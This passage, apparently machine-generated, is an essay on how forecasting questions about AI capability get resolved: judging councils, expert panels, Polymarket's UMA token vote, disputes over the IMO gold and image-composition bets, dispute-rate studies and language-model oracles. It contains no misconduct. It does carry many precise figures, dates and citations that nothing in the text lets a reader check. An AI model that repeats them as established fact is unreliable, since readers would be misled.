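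Majority rule is less obviously right when the question includes a 95% threshold. Suppose the five members put the chance that the Othello player was feasible at 97%, 96%, 96%, 90% and 80%. Three members are above 95%, so a majority vote gives yes. But the average is 91.8%, so averaging gives no. Both procedures are defensible, and a forecaster needs to know which one the council will use.

The organisers also saw no need to limit the number of judges, because they could draw some at random for each verdict. This would have made it harder to lobby or study particular judges, but it would also have made the verdict depend partly on luck. If 60% of a large pool would vote yes, a random panel of five votes yes only 68% of the time, and a panel of 21 votes yes 83% of the time. Even someone who knew the pool's opinion exactly couldn't be confident of the small panel's verdict.

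The plan was to record verdicts in an open dictionary that other forecasting projects could use. The dictionary could have become something like case law on questions such as what counts as "hard-coded" knowledge, although a verdict without reasons gives little guidance for the next case. It is unclear how many verdicts the council ever gave.

The organisers did write questions for such a council to settle. One was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021, based on a set of tasks that DeepMind had published in 2019. There were three ways to get a positive answer:

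1. A credible report that a model had reached the score on DeepMind's tasks.
2. A judgement by experts that a competent laboratory would be 95% likely to reach it if it tried.
3. A result on another benchmark that the experts were 95% confident was equally impressive.

The second route deals with experiments that nobody runs, and the third with benchmarks that fall out of use. A route like the third could have helped settle the Metaculus question about a Chinese model and GPT-4's MMLU score, if it was annulled because developers reported other tests or settings. None of the routes corrects for developers tuning a model to do well on the chosen benchmark, and the organisers acknowledged that they had no good general way to handle this.

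### Councils that estimate a number

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned a long list of AI forecasting questions. Many of them contain the placeholder "[resolution council]". Whoever ran these questions would have to recruit the council, and its best estimate would become the official answer.

Relying on the council's judgement works fairly well for quantities that exist but that nobody publishes, such as how many FLOP the largest training run has used. Another example is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China probably won't release a figure, so the council would have to make a good-faith estimate. According to the list, resolving questions about how much labour AI has automated might take a small research project.

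A council is less useful when nobody can observe the answer. One question on the list asks how much of the risk of human extinction or permanent takeover by AI comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's, the first a hundred times the size, and so on. A council could resolve it, but a note says this "defeats the point a bit", since the members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. They would be scoring forecasters by how closely their opinions matched the council's, whereas a council judging the Chinese budget question will at least have seen years of data that the forecasters lacked.

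The question of when an AI reaches GPT-4's level falls between these cases. The list gives some ways to define "similar or better performance", including benchmarks and a blinded comparison, in which judges don't know which model wrote which answer. A council could run such a comparison itself and so measure performance rather than only give an opinion, although its members would still have to choose the tasks.

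### A majority of experts

A question can also be settled by the majority opinion of a panel of experts. For example, a research institute might define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, then ask the panelists to forecast when, if ever, most of them will agree that AGI exists.

Suppose also that the median panelist gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and that the median year, if it happens, is 2050.

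The condition is easy to lose when someone repeats the date. If one expert held both median views, her probability that the panel would agree by 2050 would be

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

Her overall probability would reach 50% only when her conditional forecast reached 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80), some time after 2050. This is a rough guide to the panel as a whole, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

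Such a survey also measures what panelists expect their colleagues to think. One panelist might put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80% and be certain that her colleagues would recognise it. Another might put it at 95% but think there was a one-in-six chance that they would never agree it had arrived. Both would answer about 80%. The date is affected too, because a majority could agree several years after a system first meets the definition, or before one does if the panel is easily impressed.

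Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, discusses chains of this kind, in which people forecast what another group will predict. They let people ask about things that nobody can check in time, but he warns that each link adds indirection and work for the organisers. He also reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five different ways to define "human-level AGI" precisely. The institute's definition narrows the choice, but nobody can make a panelist apply it literally. Someone who has worked alongside an extraordinary AI for years may vote yes even though it is still mediocre at one or two occupations, while a stricter colleague may vote no because the definition includes the word "every".

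Few people who answer today will still be voting on the panel in the 2090s, so a forecast that far ahead is partly about how the institute, or its successor, will recruit new members. Sempere points out that a prize for a correct forecast is worth less if AI has made everyone immensely rich by the time it is paid, which discourages people from betting on that outcome. If forecasters also vote on the result, some will have a reason to withhold a yes vote until the year they predicted.

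### Credible reporting and a token vote

Polymarket's GPT-5 contracts relied on OpenAI's own publications and "a consensus of credible reporting", but someone still has to read the reports and tell the software whom to pay. A mechanism that does this for a prediction market is an oracle. The one Polymarket has used for most contracts of this kind is UMA, a blockchain system in which holders of the UMA token act as the final judges. In 2025 the procedure worked roughly as follows:

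1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by putting up an equal bond. If nobody does, the contract pays out.
3. After a first challenge, the system asks for a new proposal. If someone challenges that one as well, the question goes to a vote.
4. Token holders vote in secret and then reveal their votes. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has committed.

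At first almost anyone could make a proposal. In August 2025 UMA's token holders limited proposals on Polymarket to approved proposers, but still let anyone challenge them. Polymarket can also add a clarification to a contract before the vote.

The bonds discourage frivolous challenges. If the winner of a dispute gets half of the loser's bond, a challenger stands to gain $375 or lose $750, so a challenge is worthwhile only if she thinks she has at least a two-in-three chance of winning. But if she also holds 10,000 shares that will pay $1 each if she wins the dispute and nothing otherwise, a 7% chance is enough. In a contract as large as the $6 million one on the best AI model, a $750 bond is unlikely to deter anyone with a large position.

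The system rewards voters who side with the winning outcome and takes a small part of the stake of those who don't. It can't compare votes with the truth, so it rewards agreement. The designers hope the truth will be the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. This is plausible for a product release, because everyone can see whether ChatGPT offers the new model. If a contract depended on whether a model had reached "GPT-5 level", the easiest answer to agree on might be the one in the headlines. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, many outlets compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an older model's score from a different harness. A voter counting credible reports would have found a consensus for a misleading comparison.

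When votes are weighted by tokens, someone with a quarter of the tokens in a vote has as much influence as 250 people with a thousandth each. She can divide her tokens among several accounts, which makes the concentration hard to see. She may also have money on the contract she is judging. The result of the vote cannot be appealed to a higher body.

The main restraint on a large holder is that her tokens should lose value if people stop trusting the oracle. Suppose her tokens are worth $5 million and a dishonest verdict would reduce their price by 2%. She would lose $100,000, so she would profit only if she gained more than that from the contract. This protection is strongest when the lie is obvious, such as a claim that OpenAI never released GPT-5. A wrong verdict on whether one model is as capable as another would look like an honest difference of opinion, so the token's price might not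 fall at all.

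## Disputed judgements about AI capability

Four disputes from 2022 to 2025 show what happens when people disagree in good faith about AI capability and a named person, rather than a pool of token holders, decides the outcome. Two arose in Manifold markets whose creators made the final decision. The other two began as private bets, one about mathematics and one about pictures, and forecasting platforms later based questions on them.

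### Whether a rival had "strongly surpassed" OpenAI

Manifold's *Will there be an AI language model that strongly surpasses ChatGPT* drew 333 traders. OpenAI would lose if a competitor's public language model was "undoubtedly" the most accurate, reliable, capable and powerful. If people disputed which model was more powerful, a significant advantage in popularity or accessibility would decide the winner. The creator, Gen, had run a similar market for 2024 and ruled for OpenAI because it had tied with Google on Chatbot Arena and was more popular.

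By November 27, 2025, Google's Gemini 3 led, and traders wanted to know whether that was enough for a YES resolution. Gen leaned towards YES but refused to resolve early, in case OpenAI released something better before the year ended. From then until December 31, Manifold added eleven clarifications to the criteria, all AI summaries of Gen's comments.

The case for NO rested on the written criteria, in which "undoubtedly" and "strongly" set a high standard. ChatGPT still had about 80% of the market by Gen's own estimate, so any real dispute about which model was better should have been settled in OpenAI's favour, as it had been the year before. The case for YES was that no real dispute existed. Gen thought Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were ahead on every measure and took OpenAI's "code red" as a sign that the company knew it.

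On December 8, Gen explained that "strongly" had no specific metric behind it. The word was there to keep OpenAI from losing only because of release timing, for example if a rival released a model that was 0.1% better and OpenAI soon followed with a superior one. On this reading, "strongly" describes how certain it is that OpenAI had fallen behind, much more than how far. Traders who took the word in its usual sense, as a large margin, were therefore betting on a different question.

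After GPT-5.2 came out, Gen said on December 11 that the question could resolve NO only if independent tests ranked the model first. Even then, Gen would probably resolve YES if the lead was too small to show which model was better, reasoning that a company that needed extra weeks to catch up had clearly been behind. This is hard to reconcile with the criteria, under which popularity breaks a tie. It also changed the question from whether OpenAI was behind on December 31 to whether it had been behind at some point in the autumn, even though Gen had added "at the end of 2025" to the title on December 8.

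The inconsistency didn't affect the result, because GPT-5.2 did badly on the leaderboard that traders were watching. One trader reported that it was 14th in the Arena's text ranking, below GPT-5.1, and 24th without style control, where Gemini 3 was first. It ranked higher in web development, but Gen didn't consider that enough to resolve the market NO. The market resolved YES on January 1, 2026.

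The Arena ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5.2 scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.1 on Epoch's index, so voters who ranked it below GPT-5.1 were probably responding to something besides ability. The higher score doesn't show that GPT-5.2 had caught up with Gemini 3, though. YES is defensible, but the evidence for "surpassed" is better than the evidence for "strongly".

Gen could have prevented most of this by naming a leaderboard, a minimum lead and a period. For example, Gen could have required a rival to hold first place in the Arena's default text ranking for the last 30 days of the year, with a lead equivalent to winning at least 55% of direct contests against OpenAI's best model. The 30-day requirement would have dealt with the worry about release dates. Gen's next markets were about market share, which Gen described as "less vibesy".

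### A gold medal in mathematics

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers with different views of how suddenly powerful AI will arrive, looked for a prediction that would separate them. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which secondary-school students solve six problems over two days. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. He put Yudkowsky's figure at 16% or more. They were playing for "epistemic credit" instead of money, and Christiano measured it in bits. If an AI succeeded, Yudkowsky would gain

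log₂(16% ÷ 8%) = 1 bit.

If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92% ÷ 84%), or about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had made slightly different predictions. Christiano meant an AI "built before the IMO", a condition he took from the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal. Yudkowsky disliked the challenge's requirement that developers publish the AI's code before the contest, and he stood by his 16% probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduced both statements and added a rule that the market would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

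Early in 2025 a trader called AdamK wanted someone to test OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 IMO problems. He argued that a gold there should count if the model had not been exposed to them, because the capability would then exist. Eric Neyman replied that the AI had to predate the contest. He thought the market would clearly have to resolve NO if o3 won gold on the 2024 problems but no AI built before the 2025 contest won gold on that year's. Another trader explained that such a rule is needed because a model trained after a contest may have been trained on the solutions. Christiano then ruled that he would judge only on the 2025 IMO, and he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

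Before that contest, with the market at 45%, Christiano posted much longer terms on Manifold:

- The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and only fully correct solutions counted.
- A company could grade its own AI's work if its conclusion looked defensible. If the grading was seriously in doubt, Christiano would resolve to his own probability that the answers would have earned a gold.
- "Built before the IMO" meant that the software and the computers existed and that someone had already chosen the settings. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one.
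- He would trust an attempt made within a week of the contest unless there were clear signs of tampering, and would grow more suspicious after that.

After three of his points he added that he doubted any of it would come up. He admitted that Yudkowsky might claim victory for an attempt made late in 2025, and that the market would then probably resolve YES. One trader on Manifold complained that letting either man decide favoured YES, and the arithmetic supports him. If each man independently had a 20% chance of accepting a doubtful claim, the chance that at least one would accept it was 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

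On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. Three former IMO medallists had graded the proofs for the company. The threshold for gold was 35, so the model would have missed gold if it had lost a single point, and a reader of *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* acknowledged that fairer judges might have deducted one. Two days later Google DeepMind (2025) reported the same score for a version of its Gemini model. IMO coordinators had graded and certified those solutions, so the market's resolution no longer depended on whether a company's own grading was good enough.

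*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a different objection from the mathematician Terence Tao. He argued that students who might not even win bronze reliably could win gold if they had days instead of hours, could confer, or had a team leader who submitted only their best answers and quietly withdrew after a bad day. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company hadn't disclosed before the contest. Christiano's terms covered the time limit and repeated attempts, but they allowed an AI to try many approaches in parallel. They also didn't address quiet withdrawals, because one success by any company was enough. That seems reasonable for a question about whether any AI can succeed. Tao's objection matters more to someone comparing two companies' models, or a model with a student.

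According to a comment under Christiano's original post, the market resolved YES after he confirmed the result. His confirmation is more convincing than a claim of victory from Yudkowsky would have been, because Christiano had given the outcome a lower probability than Yudkowsky had.

The argument about later tests soon arose again in smaller markets. Researchers reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model available before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), could solve five of the contest's problems when run with suitable additional software. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) rejected this result because the researchers had given the model hints and generated one solution 20 times, all after the answers were public. He resolved the market NO, but promised to pay YES traders double their lost winnings if someone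 found prompts that won gold on the 2025 problems and, without changes, did about as well in 2026. Under Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, traders discussed whether the additional software also had to predate the contest. One trader who thought it did admitted that he was "not a disinterested party".

On Polymarket, the choice of sources mattered more than the AI's mathematical performance. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces a contract with $1 million in volume on whether "any AI" would get an IMO gold medal by the end of the year. The contract named two competitions for AI systems as its sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. Yes was at a tenth of a cent in the last trades listed, presumably because traders didn't expect either source to declare a winner. Manifold had already resolved to YES for the same achievement.

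Manifold's question *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* avoided most of these difficulties with a few lines of criteria. Only the 2025 problems counted, the AI had the same time limits as the students, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month.

Better wording would not have made the medal more informative, though. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano saw this risk in 2022, noting that one of the four contests would probably be quite easy. He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which was usually the sixth under his definition. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem.

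### Five pictures and several graders

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made his bet in June 2022, when image generators were bad at combining the parts of a description. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor thought fixing this would require real understanding. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of their $100 bet. On June 1, 2025, they would give the best available model five prompts and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". The writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

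Besides the astronaut, the prompts described a woman with a raven that had a key in its mouth, a man looking at a cat in a top hat, a child on a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Each also specified a style, such as stained glass or pixel art.

Three months later, Alexander announced that he had already won (*I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*). He thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced all the humans in the prompts with robots. He counted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, arguing that asking for a robot hadn't been part of the bet and had made the prompt harder. By 2025 he was saying that the two sides had agreed on the robots.

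Alexander's readers objected, and Edwin Chen had ten workers grade the images at Surge AI, the company he ran, which pays people to evaluate AI output. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama. Those who rejected it either doubted that the globe on its rear was a bell attached to it or thought the robot didn't look like a child. None recognised a farmer. Surge also asked workers to guess the prompts from the images alone, and nobody described a bell on the llama's tail. This is a useful check because a judge who knows there should be a bell is more likely to see one. Alexander withdrew his claim.

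His best argument for an early win was how little the terms required. If a model draws a scene correctly with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

A model that succeeds on average once in 15 attempts therefore passes a prompt about half the time. The skeptics' best argument relied on the phrase "in every particular", which rules out a ball that is only nearly red or an object that is only probably a bell.

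Metaculus then asked whether a model would win the bet in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022). The community forecast was 90%. Alexander cites 62% from prediction markets. In January 2024, Surge AI gave the best model, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, two out of five, and the question resolved No. A forecaster who stayed at 90% all year would have received a Baseline score of −232.

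The verdict depended on two astronaut pictures. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but workers who hadn't seen the prompt mistook the lipstick for a cherry or a tongue. Angry traders insulted Chen, though forecasters could get a fair idea of how strict he was from his 2022 grading before the question opened.

Graders still disagreed at the end of 2024. A LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Imagen 3, a later version of Google's model, a score of four out of five, while Alexander gave a three to what were probably the same images. Three was enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he waited for the deadline. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT got all five prompts right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted an orange-looking basketball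 as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus grants that Alexander won on the specifics but disputes that AI has mastered composition. Alexander's own post contains some support for this, because ChatGPT failed a harder prompt that Alexander tried afterwards, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

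A pass mark would have prevented the worst arguments. If the terms had required six out of ten graders who hadn't placed bets to accept an image, the llama image would clearly have failed in 2022. The terms could also have settled whether style counted, whether robots could replace people in the images, and whether a win before June 2025 ended the bet. One of the prompts also needed rewriting, because "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" doesn't make clear whether the man or the cat is wearing the hat.

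### "Weak AGI" and the industry experts

Victor Li opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on Manifold when Metaculus' forecast date for the arrival of "weakly general AI" was October 18, 2025. His market would resolve YES if, "in retrospect", weak AGI had been achieved by the end of 2025 and industry experts agreed.

Traders couldn't agree on what "this" referred to. One bought NO because of Metaculus' conditions about Montezuma's Revenge and a unified system. Another thought no developer would bother to remove SAT questions from its training data. A third replied that Metaculus' conditions didn't matter, because Li intended to rely on expert consensus. When a trader pressed him, Li said he would resolve YES if he believed a system was weak AGI and a majority of industry experts agreed. He admitted that this majority was a vague measure and said he would use common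 sense.

Brandon Norman wanted to bet but refused to on these terms. He argued that people in the industry would exaggerate what their products could do, and that asking them was "like asking the car salesmen how good the car is". He proposed a scientific test, such as a Turing test. Another trader replied that chatbots had already passed some versions of the Turing test, and that a very capable system might still be bad at pretending to be human. Norman agreed that the test would need a precise definition but still objected to using experts as judges.

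His point about salesmen is fair if "industry experts" means people who work for AI companies, though the phrase could also cover independent researchers. Li expected experts to err in the other direction. He thought weak AGI would basically exist by the deadline but bet on NO because he doubted the experts would recognise it.

As in Jacob Pfau's market on AI forecasters, the price combined two forecasts, here one about AI and one about experts. In March 2025 it was 29%. A trader who was 80% sure that Li would be convinced, and who thought the price was right, must have put the chance that most experts would then agree at

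0.29 ÷ 0.80 = 36%.

Li's bet also gave him a stake in his own verdict, and anyone holding YES had to persuade a judge who would lose play money by agreeing. He was open about this, and nothing suggests that he meant to rule unfairly. Pfau had avoided the problem by promising not to trade.

Li could have copied Metaculus' conditions and left out the experts, but then his question would also have depended on the missing Loebner contest. Or he could have named ten researchers who didn't work for the company in question, asked them on January 1, 2026, and required seven to say yes.

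### Causes of the disputes

Several causes contributed to each dispute.

| Dispute | Words of degree | Unclear evidence | Unclear timing | Judge's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI surpassed | "Strongly", "undoubtedly" | Leaderboards, popularity or signs of alarm at OpenAI | Behind on December 31, or at any time since Gemini 3 | None apparent |
| IMO gold | None, because the contest set a threshold | Official or company grading, hints, repeated attempts | AI built before the contest, or capable by the end of 2025 | Both judges had made forecasts, and Christiano ruled against his |
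| Image bet | "Correct in every particular" | Doubtful details, robots in place of people | Early win, or a test on June 1, 2025 | Alexander first declared himself the winner |
| Weak AGI | "Weak" | Metaculus' tests or the opinion of unnamed experts | "In retrospect" | Li held NO |

The timing would have been the easiest to fix, since one sentence could have specified when the AI had to exist and when someone had to test it. Evidence is harder to specify in advance because people don't foresee every problem. For example, people betting on AI pictures in June 2022 were unlikely to think of a rule for robots.

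Words of degree caused long arguments, which ended without agreement on what the words meant. The judges no longer needed a precise definition once GPT-5.2 came 14th and ChatGPT drew all five pictures correctly. If GPT-5.2 had finished a close second, "strongly" would have been no clearer than it was in November. The IMO market had an exact threshold, and people argued about the conditions of the test but not about what "gold" meant. However, using such a clear threshold meant that Epoch learned little from the result about progress in AI.

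Bad faith seems to have played little part in any of the four disputes. Alexander, in *Mantic Monday*, reaches the same conclusion about most of the recent non-AI disputes he reviews, such as whether a jacket worn by Ukraine's president was a suit. His exception is a Polymarket contract on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States. Traders holding YES pushed for that outcome while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended NO with two minutes of voting left, then switched to YES when it was too late to change the vote.

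The interests involved in the AI disputes were milder and public. Alexander's readers could challenge his claim because he had published the pictures, but Li's traders had no similar way to check his impression of what most experts thought.

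## How reliable consensus resolution is

A resolution can fail in three ways. First, the judges may disagree. Surge AI's workers split five to five over a bell on a llama, so another panel could easily have given a different answer. Second, the judges may agree but depart from the written criteria. This seems to have happened when Barnett's market on GPQA resolved YES after GPT-5's release, although GPT-4.5 had missed the threshold. Third, the judges may apply the criteria correctly without answering what the asker wanted to know. An AI reached the gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO, but Epoch AI learned little from this about AI progress.

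Each failure needs its own test. Counting how often two judges differ on the same questions measures agreement. Checking verdicts against the criteria measures fidelity, or whether the judges followed those criteria. Testing validity, or whether verdicts track the ability the asker cared about, requires an independent measure of that ability, but people ask whether a model is "GPT-5 level" largely because they have no such measure.

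Two questions with the same headline can measure different things, even if each platform follows its own rules exactly. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) compares Polymarket's and Kalshi's contracts on Donald Trump winning the 2024 US presidential election, which together drew more than $4 billion in trading. Polymarket's contract paid out when the news networks called the election, while Kalshi's depended on the inauguration. If Trump had won in November and died before the inauguration, the two exchanges could have paid opposite sides.

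### Errors against the written criteria

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports figures on both agreement and fidelity from an experiment in which FutureSearch researchers tested their company's own system. In the autumn of 2025, AI agents with web access wrote 14,073 questions, mostly inspired by news articles. Other agents removed duplicates and questions that looked ambiguous, poor or hard to look up, which left 1,499, all due to resolve by the end of December.

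In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%, and an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided those. Two of the Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed on 70 questions. The third agent's instructions were worded differently, and it disagreed with each of the other two on about 100 questions.

Raw agreement looks better than it is when most questions have the same answer. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

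κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

About 29% of the questions resolved Yes and 71% No, so two resolvers who guessed in those proportions would agree 0.29² + 0.71² = 59% of the time. The two agents with identical instructions agreed on 95%, which gives a high kappa of about 0.89. But if 95% of a set of capability questions resolved No, two resolvers who guessed in that proportion would agree on about 90% of them, so 90% agreement would give a kappa of about zero.

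An expert forecaster checked the system by resolving a random sample of 100 questions by hand. The system had answered two questions incorrectly and answered two others that it should have annulled. From these four errors, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Even with AI assistance, the expert took 13 minutes per question on average and up to 55 minutes for the hardest. The average is just under the limit of about 15 minutes that Metaculus sets for its administrators. Only one person checked the sample, so the experiment doesn't show how often a second expert would have disagreed.

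The annulments show that judges can agree and still be wrong. The expert thought that 3 of the 100 questions had no valid answer because the necessary data were unavailable. At that rate, about 45 of the full 1,499 should have been annulled, but the Gemini agents would have annulled none. The system annulled five, all because of the Opus tiebreaker, which was used only on questions where the other agents had disagreed. Gemini tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

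Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment, which they compare favourably with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the interval around their estimate, 1.1% to 8.4%, just includes the Metaculus figure. Their questions also stayed open for less than three months, while many on Metaculus run for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise.

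Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions were also harder to please. They rejected 12, or 8.1%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, about twice the estimated annulment rate. This need not be a contradiction, since a flaw in the wording often makes no difference to the outcome. (The paper reports that the forecasters accepted 122 questions, apparently a misprint for 112. Only the lower number matches the stated 75.2% and makes the three categories add up to 149.)

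The experiment's twelve topic groups include court cases, hurricanes and nuclear oversight in Iran, but none is about AI capability. Their criteria mostly refer to a published figure or an official act. An error rate of 5% on such questions is probably a lower limit for questions about whether one model is as good as another.

Some of the agents' difficulties would carry over to questions about AI capabilities, though. They were bad at confirming that something obscure had not happened, which a resolver must do before answering No to a question about whether any open model has reached some score. They also struggled with pages that change. When asked whether a US government website had listed certain grants during a given period, Gemini checked the current page and its "last updated" date, while Opus in some runs retrieved archived copies from that period. A resolver who checks the Arena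 leaderboard two weeks after a deadline faces the same problem.

### Disputes on Polymarket

Challengers on Polymarket put up a bond, so a dispute is a sign that someone rejects the proposed outcome strongly enough to risk money. Several counts exist:

| Count | Disputes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA's older figure, for all platforms that use it | Not stated | More than 22,000 proposed outcomes | 1.67% |
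| Wen and colleagues, to October 2025 | 558 | 140,582 Polymarket events | 0.40% |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro, January 2023 to May 2026 | 1,634 | 529,408 Polymarket markets | 0.31% |
| Jia and colleagues, to September 2026 | 4,334 | 2,123,464 proposed outcomes | 0.20% |

The first figure comes from UMA's *What is a prediction market dispute*. The others use data from *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026), *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The rates fall, but they have different denominators, so they don't form a clean trend. They all show that traders dispute well under 1% of what Polymarket lists today. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's data, only 0.31% of markets had a dispute, but those markets accounted for 8.6% of the trading volume.

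Dispute rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the source used to settle the market. Traders disputed 0.08% of the markets that settle on an automatic price feed and 0.15% of those that rely on a sports official. The rate was 1.01% where the rules named no identifiable source, and 1.64% where the outcome depended on whether a public figure or news outlet mentioned a particular word. After adjusting for topic and period, Mahrous and Di Pietro found that the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets without an identifiable source as for those with an automatic feed. They don't report a separate rate for AI contracts. A contract that settles on an Arena score is more like the price-feed markets, while one that relies on "a consensus of credible reporting" is more like the markets with higher dispute rates.

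The wording of a market's rules also matters to the chance of a dispute, but it predicts poorly whether any single market will be disputed. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules is associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. A model that Mahrous and Di Pietro trained on features of the wording ranked a disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time. But if Polymarket had reviewed the 5% of listings that the model rated riskiest, it would have caught only 27% of the disputes, and more than 98% of the listings it reviewed would not have been disputed. Wen and colleagues asked language models to identify disputed markets from the rules alone, in a sample where half had been disputed, and the best model was right 57% of the time. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from events, such as conflicting reports or a late official announcement.

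Dispute rates don't measure how often markets resolve incorrectly. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts 3,323 votes by UMA's token holders according to the outcome they chose. The outcome was "too early" in 54% of votes, Yes in 25%, No in 19% and unknown in 2%. "Too early" means that someone proposed an answer before the rules allowed one, which reveals little about whether the criteria were vague. Early proposals may explain why traders disputed 0.40% of Polymarket's contracts on whether a cryptocurrency would rise within 15 minutes, which is above the average for all markets even though these contracts leave hardly anything to interpret.

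The vote totals also don't show how often disputes reverse a proposed resolution, because a vote for Yes may either confirm the proposal or overturn it. Most disputes should also end without a vote, since a vote requires a second challenge. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) explains that a single question can leave a chain of proposals. To calculate how often challenges change the outcome, a researcher would have to compare the first proposal in each chain with the final payout. Even then, nobody would have checked the far larger number of resolutions that no trader challenged.

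### Language models checked against the platforms

Companies that run oracles want to replace some human judges with language models, and tests of this idea have produced accuracy figures by subject. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* tested a system built on GPT-4o that looked up 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. In a Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models vote on 1,189 Kalshi questions and gave more weight to the more confident models.

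| Subject | Chainlink, one model | Kota, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 66.1% |
| Companies | Not reported | 58.0% |
| All subjects | 89.3% | 83.4% |

Chainlink sells oracle services and was testing its own system. It used only markets with more than $100,000 in volume, which the press probably covered well. Kota also points out that Chainlink didn't exclude events the model could have learned about in training. Kota reduced this risk by using only markets that closed after April 2025, although one of the models is GPT-5 nano in the thesis's text and GPT-4o in its tables.

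In both sources, consensus is far more reliable for sports than for politics or cryptocurrency, though the sources rank those two differently. Neither provides much evidence about AI capability questions. In Kota's closest category, science and technology, the models got six of ten questions right. With so few questions, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the platform. Chainlink compared its system's answers with Polymarket's recorded outcomes, and Kota used Kalshi's. If Kalshi's staff had misread a rule, a model that applied it correctly would have been marked wrong. The same limitation applies to Wen and colleagues' comparison of five language models with UMA's final decisions on 259 disputed markets. The models had the rules and could search for information from before the decision, and they matched UMA between 71% and 90%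 of the time. This is a respectable result on contested questions, but it doesn't show whether UMA was right, because the models and the token holders could have relied on the same misleading headline.

Wen and colleagues also ran each model three times. A version of GPT-4o designed for web search gave the same answer every time on 86% of the markets, compared with 64% for ordinary GPT-4o, but it matched UMA's official answer less often (71% compared with 78%).

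Kota's results support the same point about agreement between models. When all three models gave the same answer, they were right 88% of the time, and when they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but unanimous verdicts were so much more common that they account for 114 of the 203 wrong majority verdicts. In one unanimous error, the models had to determine whether the S&P 500 stock index had passed 6,699.99 by the start of 2026. It had, but their search found only old forecasts, and all three took the lack of a report as evidence that it hadn't.

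### Five judges who are each right 80% of the time

The usual argument for a panel is that several judges make fewer mistakes than one. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that this is true when the question has a correct answer, each judge is more likely than not to find it, and the judges make their mistakes independently.

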